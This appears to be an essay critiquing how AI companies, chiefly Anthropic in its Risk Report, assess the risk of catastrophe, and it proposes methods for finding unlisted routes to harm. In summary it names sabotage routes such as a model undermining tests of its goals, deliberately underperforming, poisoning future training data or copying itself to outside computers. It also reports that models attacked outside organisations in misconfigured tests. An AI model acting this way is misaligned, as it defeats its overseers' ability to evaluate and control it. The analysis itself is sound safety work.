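No AI company or outside evaluator appears to publish premortems or key assumptions checks under those names, though some may do them privately. The closest published practice is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). To assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it, Anthropic makes four claims about the model, including that it couldn't undermine the company's tests of its goals. Anthropic also asks whether the model could have distorted the evidence about its abilities by deliberately doing badly.

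The report then describes eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers, and spends about a page on other routes. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked outside organisations during badly configured safety tests, which matches none of the eight. Those attacks fell far short of the catastrophes within the report's scope, so it didn't need to cover them, but the omission shows how easily a careful list can miss a route that seems obvious afterwards.

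Anthropic gives its conclusions in words, such as "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage. Nobody can score that phrase for accuracy, and one reader might take it to mean 0.01% while another takes it to mean 2%.

Company safety policies usually don't require a search for routes to harm that an assessment has missed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy also called for a written case that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. An assessor can fully meet such a requirement without considering a danger that nobody has listed.

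In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that five company policies from 2023 to 2025 guard against dangers the companies can foresee but make little allowance for others, and that none includes a process for estimating probabilities. Anthropic, for example, promised a convincing case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Companies have since revised some of these policies, and Anthropic's risk report is more thorough than anything the 2025 policies required. But the basic criticism still applies, because the report gives no overall probability and only briefly discusses other routes to harm.

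The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly judged that companies were doing more evaluations, but that these covered a narrow range of risks, had weak validity and received outside review that was "far from independent". The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but a ranking shows only which company is ahead. The scope of an assessment can also shrink over time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that Anthropic's August report defines the threshold for new biological weapons by whether AI can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways AI might help develop them.

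Companies could borrow better methods from other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes hazard identification workshops, in which engineers brainstorm early in a project about what could go wrong, what might trigger it and which controls would stop it. Other methods prompt the team with "what if" questions. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that safety tests are limited by what evaluators can imagine and suggests having people and AI systems make up stories about possible disasters. That should widen the range of risks considered, but someone still has to estimate how likely each story is.

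A company could also measure how complete its lists are. Before releasing a model, it would publish every route to harm it had considered, and after each incident an outside reviewer would check whether the cause was on the list. If six of the first 20 incidents had unlisted causes, the company would know that its lists missed the causes of about 30% of ordinary incidents. The share for catastrophes might be quite different, but 30% would be a better starting point than assuming that the list is complete.
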